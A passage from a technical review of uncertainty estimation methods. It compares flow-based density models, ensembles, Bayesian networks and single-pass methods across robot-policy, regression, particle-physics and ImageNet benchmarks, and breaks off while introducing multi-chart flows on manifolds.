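Flow-matching models need a different uncertainty score because their densities take too much computation to evaluate in high dimensions. Many recent robot policies are flow-matching models that generate a short sequence of movements from camera images and a written instruction. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) derive a score for these policies from the velocities that the networks already compute.

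1. Mutual information equals the average KL divergence of each member's distribution from the ensemble average.
2. This is at most the average KL divergence between pairs of members.
3. For two flow-matching distributions given the same observation, the KL divergence can be written in terms of their velocities $u^1$ and $u^2$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^1 \,\|\, p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_s \sim p^1_s}\bigl[\lVert u^1_s(x_s) - u^2_s(x_s)\rVert^2\bigr]\, ds .$$

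Here time runs from noise at $s=0$ to the finished movement at $s=1$, the reverse of the convention used earlier for images. Each member generates a few movements in small time steps. At every step, the method compares that member's velocity with the others' velocities at the same point and adds up the weighted squared differences to get a score called velocity-field disagreement.

Suppose two members predict a single number, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 1 apart. Their velocities differ by $(1-s)/(1-2s+2s^2)$, which is 1 at $s = 0$ and $s = 0.5$, and 0.12 at $s = 0.9$. The exact KL divergence is 0.5, and a sum over ten time steps gives 0.498. For trained networks the score is approximate, because the theorem assumes exact velocity fields.

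The score can also be far larger than the mutual information. With two members, mutual information can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and it nearly reaches that limit once the two predictions no longer overlap. The KL divergence keeps growing with the distance between their means, and is 50 when they are 10 apart. This growth may be useful for a robot, because a large disagreement about where to move an arm is usually more dangerous than a small one.

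Römer and colleagues report that the score detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. They also used it to choose tasks and starting positions for new human demonstrations. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the average success rate across three real-world tasks rose from 39% to 47%. They argue that an unfamiliar observation does not reliably predict failure in modern policies. For example, a robot might handle a cup well on a new tablecloth. A density over camera images could raise an alarm in this case, but members that agree on the movement would not.

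### Leaving ignorance to a separate predictor

Flow ensembles use the same networks to model both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *HybridFlow* (Van Katwyk and Bergen, 2025) uses a separate model for each. A conditional masked autoregressive flow learns $p(y \mid x)$, and the variance of its samples is the aleatoric uncertainty. A separate predictor makes the prediction. It can be any model that returns several predictions for the same input, such as an ensemble or a network with dropout left on, and the variance of those predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two variances. Someone who already has a good predictor can keep it, along with its usual training loss.

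The predictor receives $x$ and the flow's base point $z$, which the flow computes from the true outcome $y$ during training. In use, $y$ is unknown, so the predictor receives the mean of the base distribution instead of $z$. Because the flow is invertible, $x$ and $z$ together determine $y$ exactly, and a predictor could do well in training simply by learning to invert the flow. Its epistemic uncertainty would then partly reflect how well it had learned the inversion rather than what it had learned about the outcome.

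The largest test, with 795 training images, was estimating the distance to each point in a photograph of a room. The three comparison methods train a network to output a mean and a variance together. A lower calibration error is better.

| Method | Mean squared error | Calibration error, total | Calibration error, aleatoric | Calibration error, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood with dropout | 0.129 | 3.07 | 4.42 | 2.98 |
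| Reweighted likelihood with dropout | 0.134 | 4.63 | 2.32 | 10.96 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.166 | 4.38 | 3.70 | 12.25 |
| HybridFlow | 0.058 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 4.14 |

The same predictor without any uncertainty estimate had a mean squared error of 0.057. The flow therefore didn't improve the predictor's accuracy, and the comparison methods probably did worse because learning the mean and variance together made the predicted mean less accurate. HybridFlow's total calibration is much better, but its epistemic calibration is worse than that of the simplest method. The epistemic column is hard to interpret because observed outcomes include noise, and intervals for epistemic uncertainty alone should miss many of them even when the estimate is perfect.

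HybridFlow had the lowest error among the methods with uncertainty estimates on nine of 12 small regression datasets, including two ties, and the lowest total negative log-likelihood on 11. On the remaining dataset, its negative log-likelihood was 52.2, compared with −2.9 for the Gaussian likelihood, which means it gave some outcomes extremely low densities. Van Katwyk and Bergen also used it to imitate slow physical simulations of ice sheets up to 2100. Its mean squared error was 1.20 for Antarctica and 1.02 for Greenland, compared with 3.05 and 9.87 for a Gaussian process. Its intervals contained 95% of the outcomes for Antarctica and 96% for Greenland. Training took longer than for the simpler methods, at 36 hours compared with 25 in the room test.

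HybridFlow does not estimate uncertainty about the flow's density estimate. Van Katwyk and Bergen suggest adding an ensemble of flows to do this, but expect this uncertainty to be small because of the flow's size. That may be too optimistic, because when a flow misses a pattern, its noise estimate tends to include the resulting error. The predictor's variance may then count some of that error a second time.

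### Penalizing disagreement about an input

Ensembles can also express doubt about the density of an input. In 2018, Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed doing this with WAIC, a score named after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data. For an ensemble of density models, it is

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

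and a low value marks an input as unfamiliar. Suppose three flows trained on photographs give a photograph log densities of −99, −100 and −101, and give a house number −70, −80 and −90. The house number has the higher average, at −80 compared with −100. But its variance is 66.7, while the photograph's is 0.7. The scores are therefore −146.7 for the house number and −100.7 for the photograph, which puts them in the right order.

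Small differences between the flows' log-likelihoods are enough for the variance penalty to matter. In the Glow experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues, the average log-likelihood was about 2,290 nats higher for house numbers than for photographs. If all the flows gave each photograph the same log-likelihood, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers would reverse the order, because the penalty would be $48^2$, or about 2,300. That standard deviation is only 0.016 nats for each of the image's 3,072 values.

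The size of WAIC's variance penalty is somewhat arbitrary. Switching from nats to bits multiplies the average by 1.44 but the variance by 2.08, which can change the ranking. WAIC also depends on the coordinates, because changing them adds the same amount to every member's log density at a given point. This shifts the average but does not change the variance. The variance alone would therefore be a more stable score, as is the mutual information that Berry and Meger chose over WAIC.

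WAIC corrects the likelihood paradox only if log-likelihoods vary more across the ensemble for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, and maximum-likelihood training doesn't guarantee this. Every Glow model in an ensemble has coupling layers that predict pixels from their neighbours, so all the models may assign a high density to an image of a plain wall for the same reason.

### Bayesian flows

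A Bayesian flow learns a distribution over the weights of one flow, so it needs only one training run. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026) study such flows for particle physics in *Know What You Don't Flow*. In this field, a flow can replace slow simulations of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists who compare the flow's output with real collisions need to know how far off its density might be.

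Each weight has a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and width. If $q(\theta)$ is the distribution over all the weights, $p(\theta)$ the prior and $N$ the number of training examples, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \log p_\theta(x_b), \qquad \theta \sim q(\theta),$$

for a batch of $B$ examples. The second term is the usual log-likelihood, computed with randomly drawn weights. It favours narrow distributions around settings that fit the data. The first term penalizes departures from the prior and keeps the distributions from becoming too narrow, but it matters less as $N$ grows. After training, one draws many settings of the weights, computes the density at $x$ with each and takes the variance, $\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta(x)]$.

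Butter and colleagues ran a simple test in which the true density rose steadily from one side of a square to the other. As the training set grew from 125 to 512,000 points, the median spread fell about 64-fold, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as the standard error of a histogram does. The choice of prior had little effect, even when its width ranged from 0.01 to 1,000.

The pattern was less clear for simulated collisions that produce top quarks, each described by 16 numbers. With few training events, a flow with 6.4 million weights had more uncertainty than one with 1.3 million, which the researchers attribute to known instabilities in large Bayesian networks. Their uncertainties matched at around 100,000 events. Once the number of events reached the number of weights, both flows departed slightly from the expected rate, probably because the spread had begun to include other kinds of error.

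An uncertainty estimate can fall at the right rate and still be miscalibrated. A spread that is always half the typical error also falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but its 95% intervals would contain the true density only about 67% of the time. Butter and colleagues tested the Bayesian flow's rate and its dependence on the prior, but they tested calibration on a different model, which they call a heteroscedastic flow.

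The heteroscedastic flow has a second network that predicts $\sigma(x)$, the typical size of the flow's error at $x$. Training compares the flow's density directly with a target density and penalizes a $\sigma$ that is too small or too large for the observed error. When Butter and colleagues added random errors of up to 10% to the target, the predicted $\sigma$ grew with them. At 10%, the flow's errors divided by $\sigma$ followed a standard Gaussian almost exactly. The Bayesian flow's spread did not track the added errors. The predicted $\sigma$ was the same for 125 training points as for 512,000. The Bayesian spread therefore measures how much the density might change with more of the same data, while $\sigma$ measures how far the density is from its target for other reasons.

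The heteroscedastic flow needs a target density, which is rarely known outside toy problems. For the collisions, Butter and colleagues built a substitute by training a rough flow, training a classifier to distinguish its samples from the training events, and using the classifier's output to correct the rough flow's density. The final flow closely followed this corrected target, including the target's remaining errors of about one percent in sparsely populated regions. The final flow's $\sigma$ measures its distance from the corrected target, so it can't reveal errors in that target.

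### Errors that every member shares

Members of an ensemble can give nearly the same density and all be wrong. Suppose five models each fit a single Gaussian to 10,000 outcomes, half of them near +1 and half near −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. All five give a density of about 0.397 at zero and typically differ by about 0.0004. The true density there is below $10^{-21}$. With a million outcomes each, their estimates would differ by about a tenth as much but would still be near 0.397, because more data reduces only the variance term of the error.

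Flows can fit far more shapes than a Gaussian, but flows with the same architecture share limits. For example, they all leave some probability between well-separated clusters. Ensemble members usually also share an optimizer, learning rate and stopping rule, which favour some fits over others. Using different random starts and resampled data does not vary the architecture or these training choices.

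Badaracco and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty of a flow ensemble covers its actual error. They trained 512 flows of the same design, each on its own resample of 100,000 points, and drew ensembles of up to 128 from them. They then froze the flows and combined them as

$$g(x) = \sum_i w_i f_i(x), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $f_i$ is the density from flow $i$. The weights $w_i$ can be negative. Fitting them by maximum likelihood also gives an estimate of how uncertain they are.

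The test adjusts the weights within their uncertainty to match new data from the true distribution, then checks whether 500 adjustable local corrections to the density improve the match by more than chance would explain. If the uncertainty covers the error, the median p-value is 0.5. A low p-value means the model does not fit the new data even after allowing for its uncertainty. For comparison, a second version treats the fitted weights as exact. The lowest p-value either version could return was about 0.01.

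| Data | Flows in the ensemble | New data points | Median p-value, weights exact | Median p-value, weights uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy | 32 | 50,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Two-dimensional toy | 128 | 50,000 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Two-dimensional toy | 128 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Four-dimensional jet features | 128 | 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In two dimensions, allowing for the uncertainty of 128 flows restored agreement with the data for up to 200,000 new points. In four dimensions, where the data were learned features of jets (the sprays of particles that collisions produce), allowing for the uncertainty made no visible difference at any ensemble size. The ensemble's density was clearly off around sharp peaks, and the uncertainty in the weights was negligible compared with this error. Badaracco and colleagues conclude that the flows were misspecified, meaning that no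 plausible reweighting of them could reproduce the true density.

The study tested a narrow form of ensemble uncertainty, which allowed for different weightings of frozen flows but not for changes within any flow. It did not use the spread between members directly. Retraining the whole ensemble on many simulated datasets would have been a fuller test, but the researchers judged that it would take too much computation. Some of the error may come from training choices rather than the architecture, since all 512 flows had the same dropout rate and learning rate and stopped training early.

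Gaussian mixtures did better on the same jet features. Badaracco and colleagues could calculate the uncertainty of every mixture parameter and refit the whole model on simulated datasets. With 256 or 512 Gaussians and 100,000 training points, the mixtures passed the test up to about 20,000 new points, where the flow ensembles had failed completely. It was therefore possible to learn the density to this accuracy from the available data. With only 128 Gaussians, the mixture was too simple for the data and did visibly worse.

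A shared error also limits how much more training data helps. If a model with $P$ parameters can represent the true density, its average KL divergence from the truth after training on $N$ points is about $P/(2N)$. For a Gaussian with two parameters and 100,000 points, that is 0.00001 nats. A misspecified model has an additional error that doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. Badaracco and colleagues explain that a powerful test detects a divergence of $D$ nats after roughly $1/D$ new points. If the additional error is 0.0001 nats, the test can detect it with about 10,000 new points, even if the model trained on billions.

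New data can test a density estimate only in the regions where they fall. Far from the training data, flows of the same design may spread their remaining probability in similar ways, so their density estimates for an unusual input can agree even without evidence to support them. Adding a different kind of model to the ensemble, such as a Gaussian mixture, could expose some of these errors, but only where its errors differ from those of the flows.

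## How flows compare with ensembles and Bayesian networks

A density over inputs or features shows whether a network trained on examples similar to a given input. Disagreement within an ensemble, or between weights drawn from a Bayesian posterior, shows whether the training data determine the answer. High density usually coincides with low disagreement, because a network that trains on many similar examples tends to learn what to predict for them. But sometimes a few similar examples are enough to determine the answer, or even a large number are not.

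### Three cases where they differ

Suppose the outcome is twice the input, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The training set has 50 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and another 50 between 2 and 3. At 1.5, in the middle of the gap, the input density is zero, so a density score flags the input. Now take an ensemble of straight lines, each fitted to its own resample of the data. The standard deviation of their predictions at $x$ is about

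$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{(x-1.5)^2}{108}},$$

which is 0.018 at $x = 0$, where there are plenty of data, and only 0.010 at 1.5. The ensemble is most certain in the middle of the gap, and it is right, because the true function is a straight line. Its certainty comes from the assumption that the function can't bend. An ensemble of flexible networks might disagree in the gap, and in a Bayesian network the prior determines how much bending to expect there.

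In the second case the data are dense but the function changes too fast. Suppose there are 100 inputs evenly spaced between 0 and 1, with no noise, and the new input lies halfway between two of them. A Gaussian process needs an assumption about how quickly values change, commonly that values a distance $d$ apart have correlation $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$. If $\ell$ is 0.1, observing the data reduces the standard deviation at the new input to less than 0.2% of its original value. If $\ell$ is 0.001, the standard deviation barely falls. The input density is 1 in both cases. With 10,000 inputs, the fast function would be as well determined as the slow one was with 100, but the density would still be 1. A pseudo-count would rise with the larger dataset, but it would be the same for both functions.

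An ensemble of neural networks doesn't automatically behave like the Gaussian process. Networks tend to learn slow patterns first, so every member may smooth over the fast changes and treat them as noise. The members then agree, so their mutual information is close to zero. The ensemble reveals the problem only if its members fit the training points closely and their predictions differ between those points.

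The third case is an input far from the training data. Suppose there are 10,000 training inputs between 0 and 1, and the outcome equals the input plus the same noise as before. Beyond 1, where there are no data, the true function stays at 1. At $x = 5$, an ensemble of straight lines predicts 5 with a standard deviation of 0.016. The error is 4, about 250 times that standard deviation. Networks built from ReLU units also continue in straight lines far from the data, though their slopes may differ more. A density score flags the input even if the ensemble members agree closely.

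The gap and the distant input produce the same pair of scores, a density of zero and close agreement between ensemble members. The ensemble is right in the gap but wrong at 5, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases. A cautious user could flag an input whenever either score is bad, which would cause false alarms in the gap. These are a minor problem if a person can check the flagged inputs, but not if many of the system's inputs fall in the gap.

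### The 2026 benchmark

The most complete recent comparison is the *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, which covers 23 methods and a single-network baseline on ImageNet. They adapted a pretrained ResNet-50 to each method and averaged the results over three runs.

In selective prediction, the network can abstain on the images with the highest total uncertainty. The score is its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all possible rejection rates, so it depends on both the network's overall accuracy and how well its uncertainty ranks errors above correct predictions. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would score 0.80 if it rejected images at random and about 0.98 if it always rejected its errors first.

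For OOD detection, the score is the AUROC of each method's epistemic uncertainty. The near-OOD images come from two collections of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, one chosen to be easily confused with those classes. The far-OOD images are photographs of textures and of wild plants and animals. Hofman and colleagues also trained smaller networks on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set and four other collections as the far-OOD set.

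| Method | ImageNet: selective prediction | ImageNet: near OOD | ImageNet: far OOD | CIFAR-10: near OOD | CIFAR-10: far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
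| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Posterior Network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

On ImageNet, the Posterior Network came last at both near-OOD and far-OOD detection, barely beating chance. It came second to last in selective prediction, well below the single network. The deep ensemble had the best selective prediction score. It was also clearly better than the single network at far-OOD detection, but hardly better at near-OOD detection.

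The ensemble did this even though its members had fewer sources of variation than usual. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), members normally differ in both their random starting weights and the order of their training data. On ImageNet, all ten members started from the same pretrained weights, so they differed only through the randomness of further training.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fits a Gaussian to each class's features. Its density was better than the single network at far-OOD detection but almost ten points worse at near-OOD detection. The benchmark computed its selective prediction score of 0.928 from the entropy of the network's output, so that score is not evidence about densities.

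The weak near-OOD result may come from having too little data to fit each Gaussian, though Hofman and colleagues did not test this explanation. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, while an average ImageNet class has 1,281 training images, too few to fit a full covariance matrix. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 features and about 4,500 training images per class. On CIFAR-10, the density did better than the single network on both OOD tests and slightly better than the deep ensemble on the far-OOD test (0.935 compared with 0.928).

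The CIFAR-10 result is the clearest recent comparison in favour of a density, but it uses Gaussians rather than a flow. The density's lead also depends on how the ensemble is scored. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble and takes the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives each class. Its epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that those limits allow. This score raised far-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 to 0.952, well ahead of the density.

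A poor choice of score can also remove the ensemble's advantage. With zero-one loss instead of entropy, the same ImageNet ensemble had a far-OOD AUROC of about 0.76, lower than the single network's, because its members usually agree on the top class.

### Choosing what to label

The benchmark's active learning tests used CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, one of handwritten letters and one synthetic. Hofman and colleagues ran each method five times on CIFAR-10 and ten times on the tabular datasets. After each round, they trained a new network on all the labels collected so far, and they scored each method by the network's accuracy averaged over the rounds. Margin sampling, a simple baseline, chooses the inputs whose two most probable classes are closest in probability.

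| Model and rule for choosing examples | Letters | Synthetic table | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, at random | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Bayesian neural network, mutual information | 0.955 | 0.316 | 0.783 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, density | 0.943 | 0.693 | 0.814 |
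| Posterior Network, evidence | 0.880 | 0.390 | 0.795 |

On the synthetic table, selecting inputs by epistemic uncertainty was worse than selecting them at random for every method shown. Part of the shortfall comes from the models, since some may have learned poorly from their 100 initial labels. But the selection rule caused much of it, since Deep Deterministic Uncertainty's score rose from 0.693 to 0.839 when it used total uncertainty instead of density. This is probably because the lowest-density inputs are outliers, which help little in learning the boundaries between classes.

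The ensemble's lead on CIFAR-10 is also weak evidence that its uncertainty estimates are good. An ensemble trained on randomly chosen examples matched a single network trained on examples chosen by margin sampling, so most of the gain came from averaging ten predictions.

### Why Posterior Networks did worse than in 2020

In the original experiments, Posterior Networks were far better than ensembles at recognizing classes held out of two small tabular datasets. In their designers' 2021 tests on photographs, they did slightly worse than an ensemble of five networks. The 2026 CIFAR-10 results fit that pattern, but the collapse on ImageNet is surprising. Hofman and colleagues reported the collapse but did not test its cause, so several explanations remain possible.

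One possible cause of the failure is the number of classes. A Posterior Network gives every class a prior count of 1, so the total prior count equals 10 examples on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. To give the right class a probability of 0.9, with no evidence for the others, the network needs a pseudo-count of 80 with 10 classes but 8,990 with 1,000 classes, about seven times the number of training images in an average ImageNet class. The encoder can reach that count only by packing the features of each class tightly together, which may also pull in unfamiliar images. This explanation is based on arithmetic, and nobody has shown that the number of classes caused the failure.

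There is some evidence that Posterior Networks are harder to train with more classes. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained them on both CIFAR datasets. With 10 classes, accuracy was 88.2%, the same as for an ordinary network. With 100 classes, it was 52.0%, compared with 61.0% for the ordinary network.

They attribute the drop to the feature dimension. Training the encoder and flows together was stable only with at most 10 feature dimensions, which they found too few for 100 classes. The 2026 benchmark used 16 dimensions for 1,000 classes. The two explanations are hard to separate because more classes need more dimensions, and more dimensions make the flows harder to train.

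The benchmark used simple flows, with six radial layers for each class that push points towards or away from a centre. It didn't include spline or coupling flows, which can fit more complicated shapes, or a flow fitted to the features of an already trained classifier. Its results are therefore weak evidence about flows in general.

Such a test would help show whether joint training is to blame. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fits its density after training and did much better on ImageNet, but it also uses Gaussians, more features and a constraint on the encoder. In the 2020 experiments, fitting the flows after training helped on one table and hurt on the other.

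Differences between the tests explain some of the change in results since 2020, but not the collapse in performance. The 2020 tests used a few classes held out from tabular data, while the new ones use photographs from other datasets. The metric also changed from AUC-PR to AUROC, but a score that hardly separates familiar from unfamiliar images would look poor under either.

The benchmark may understate how well the method can perform, because Hofman and colleagues generally took settings from the original papers, whose experiments were much smaller than ImageNet. Another reason for caution is that the Natural Posterior Network had a far-OOD AUROC of 0.220 on CIFAR-10, so it usually assigned more evidence to the unfamiliar image than to the familiar one. Its selective prediction score of 0.888, compared with 0.993 for a single network, suggests that this classifier had trained badly.

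### When familiar images get worse

An OOD test uses images from a different source than the training data, but many systems receive familiar images that gradually deteriorate, through fog or a dirty lens. For these systems, it is useful to test whether uncertainty is higher on the images the network gets wrong. Postels and colleagues did this in 2021 for several methods that need only one pass through the network. They damaged CIFAR photographs in 15 ways at five levels of severity and averaged the results over five runs. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using damaged photographs and a driving simulator in which dusk and rain set in.

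Their AUROC is the chance that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one. They call this calibration, though AUROC measures only the ranking.

| Uncertainty score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street photographs | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy of one network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
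| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Gaussian-process output layer | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Gaussian mixtures on features trained to reconstruct the input | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| Posterior Network | 0.784 | 0.743 | – | – |

Scores based on feature densities mostly did worse than the output entropy of an ordinary network, which requires no extra computation. In the driving simulator, the density in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty was worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain much information that has no bearing on whether the prediction is correct. Suppose fog lowers the density of 1,000 photographs and the network still classifies 900 of them correctly. The low density shows that the photographs are unusual, but it may not show which 100 the network misclassified.

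The comparison is somewhat unfair to Deep Deterministic Uncertainty because it used only the method's density and left out its output entropy. It still shows that a density is a poor measure of likely error.

The good results for ensembles are consistent with Ovadia (2019), *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which reported surprisingly strong results under shifted data for some methods that average over several models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), however, ensembles reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy but still left a large one. That paper tested small classifiers trained on top of large satellite-image models as clouds covered more of each image. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, had almost no effect, with a calibration error of 0.400 before and 0.403 after for one model. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar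 accuracy.

That result agrees with the 2021 table, where a Gaussian-process output layer was the best single-pass method. But on ImageNet in 2026, one such method, SNGP, did worse than an ordinary network on all three tests, scoring 0.892 on selective prediction, 0.752 on near OOD and 0.767 on far OOD.

Other single-pass methods can still compete with ensembles. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes a classifier that mixes several Dirichlet predictions, one for each class. Trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 91.6 at detecting house numbers, compared with 84.8 for an ensemble of five, and had nearly the same accuracy. This result supports single-pass methods in general rather than density models in particular.

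### What the methods cost

The main advantage of a density model is that it needs only one network. In the *probly* benchmark, a single model took about three hours to train on ImageNet, and an ensemble took about 25. On CIFAR-10, the single model took half an hour and the ensemble took five hours. The table gives the computational requirements with the benchmark's settings.

| Method | Networks to train | Passes per prediction | Extra numbers to store |
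|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 10 | Nine more sets of weights |
| Dropout | 1 | 100 | None |
| Bayesian neural network | 1 | 100 | A standard deviation for each weight |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 1 | 1 | A mean and covariance for each class |
| Posterior Network | 1 | 1 | A small flow for each class |

An ensemble therefore takes a lot of compute to train, but it can need less for prediction than a Bayesian network or dropout, depending on the number of samples. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that ensembles need about as much compute for prediction as other approximate Bayesian methods. On ImageNet, dropout with a hundred passes scored no better than one ordinary pass.

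A density model uses a single network, but the density itself can need more memory than the network. With 2,048 features, a full covariance matrix contains about 2.1 million distinct values. A separate matrix for each of 1,000 classes brings the total to 2.1 billion, about eight times the number of weights in ten ResNet-50 networks. Sharing one covariance matrix between all classes would reduce this to 2.1 million but would fit the features less closely. The flows in a Posterior Network are much smaller. Each radial layer in 16 dimensions has 18 parameters, so six layers for each of 1,000 classes need only 108,000.

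Attempts to make ensembles use fewer resources have mostly lost what makes them useful. BatchEnsemble shares one set of weights and rescales it slightly for each member. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 it closely matched a single network in accuracy, calibration and OOD detection, with low epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues found it slightly worse than a single network on all three tests. They also tried sharing everything except the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the mutual information of ten such members detected OOD inputs no better than guessing, probably because the members all received the same features.

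### Which method to use

The entropy of a classifier's own output is the first measure to try for deciding when it should abstain on ordinary inputs. On ImageNet, an ensemble raised the selective prediction score by only 0.008 and took about eight times as much training. An ensemble is easier to justify when input quality may deteriorate, because its uncertainty still separated right answers from wrong ones on damaged images. Dropout did about as well in those tests and takes less compute than an ensemble for a network that already uses it, if there is enough compute for the extra passes.

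For flagging unfamiliar images, an ensemble is the safest choice, preferably with its members' disagreement scored in more than one way. Hofman and colleagues recommend ensembles to anyone who needs one method for every task, and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty where efficiency matters. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty seems a sound choice for a problem like CIFAR-10, with few classes and thousands of images in each, but it is harder to defend for ImageNet, given the poor near-OOD result. No result in the benchmark justifies choosing Posterior Networks over either of these methods.

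Margin sampling takes little compute and is hard to outperform for choosing which examples to label, though an ensemble may help by making better predictions. A density model is a risky choice because it can select outliers, which use up the labelling budget.

A conditional flow can model a regression outcome whose distribution has several peaks, and an ensemble of such flows adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. An input density is most useful where all the members of an ensemble are likely to extrapolate in the same way, as in the example at $x = 5$. It can also be used when there are no labels, which an ensemble of classifiers needs. For example, simple density thresholds with flows have worked well for finding anomalous rows in unlabelled tables.

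## Covering the data with several flows

Most of the flows described so far use one invertible map for all the data. Such a map preserves the overall shape of the space it starts from, so a single flow with a Gaussian base can't exactly fit data that form separate clusters or a closed loop. Since 2021, researchers have tried dividing the data among several flows, each modeling one region.

### Bridges and gaps

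A flow that fits two clusters of data has to leave a bridge of probability between them, as in the earlier example with outcomes near +1 and −1. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because a continuous map turns a straight line between two base points into an unbroken path. Coomans, Nimier-David and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection*, state more generally that no continuous map with a continuous inverse can match a flat space of any dimension to data in separate pieces. Such a map also can't match a flat space to a closed, bounded shape such as a circle or sphere, because flat space goes on forever.

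To make the bridge very faint, a flow must cross the gap very steeply. In the example, if the gap is the interval from −0.7 to 0.7 and the map has slope $s$ there, the gap holds a probability of about $0.56/s$. Reducing this probability to one in a million requires a slope of 560,000, and an error of $10^{-7}$ in the base point then moves the outcome by 0.056. Only an infinite slope would remove the bridge completely. In *Density estimation on smooth manifolds with normalizing flows*, Kalatzis, Ye and colleagues (2021) call this mismatch of shapes a known failure of flows and cite a 2020 paper by Cornish and colleagues, among others.

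Noise gives the two Gaussian peaks in the example a positive density everywhere, so in principle a continuous map can fit them exactly. But the slope of that map at 0 is about $5 \times 10^{20}$, which no trained network will reach.

The bridge does little harm to a density score on a single outcome. A threshold that accepts 99% of the true outcomes is a density of 0.072, and the bridge's density falls below it once the slope exceeds about 5.5. The harm can be greater in two or more dimensions, because the flow can also squeeze the bridge sideways. Suppose two round clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, have their centres 2 apart, and a bridge of length 1.4 holds 0.5% of the probability. If the bridge is 0.1 wide, its density is 0.036, far below the clusters' peak of 8. If it is 0.0001 wide, its density is 36, so a point on it scores higher than any training example. As with any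 leftover probability, maximum likelihood doesn't favour the wide bridge over the narrow one. A random test input would almost never land on such a narrow bridge, so a benchmark would probably miss it, but a search for high-density inputs could find it.

A closed loop causes the opposite error. A flow with a one-dimensional base can bend a line almost into a circle, but the two ends can't meet. A suitable map could still cover the circle evenly except for a single point, but in practice the ends stop short and leave a wider gap. In *Learning Geometry and Topology via Multi-Chart Flows*, Yu, Hauberg and colleagues (2026) fitted single flows to points spread evenly around a circle, and the samples left part of it empty. A familiar input that falls in this gap looks unfamiliar. Coomans and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Batson and colleagues that found the same kind of false alarm in anomaly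 detection with autoencoders. Ordinary data points had large reconstruction errors because the model had the wrong shape.

One remedy is to keep a single flow and change its base distribution. If the base already has two clusters, the flow can fit two clusters of data without a steep crossing. A 2022 method by Stimper and colleagues learns the base, but Yu and colleagues object that it gives no coordinates of lower dimension than the data. That limitation matters for measuring distances along a curved surface, but less for someone who only needs a density.

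### Manifolds, charts and atlases

The other remedy comes from geometry. A manifold is a curved surface that looks flat up close, usually with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a circle in a two-dimensional plane is a one-dimensional manifold because any short piece of it looks nearly straight. A chart is an invertible map between one region of the manifold and a flat coordinate space. An atlas is a collection of charts that together cover the manifold.

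The angle almost works as a single chart for the circle, but 0° and 360° are the same point. Two charts solve the problem.

- Chart A covers everything except the rightmost point, with angles between 0° and 360°.
- Chart B covers everything except the leftmost point, with angles between −180° and 180°.

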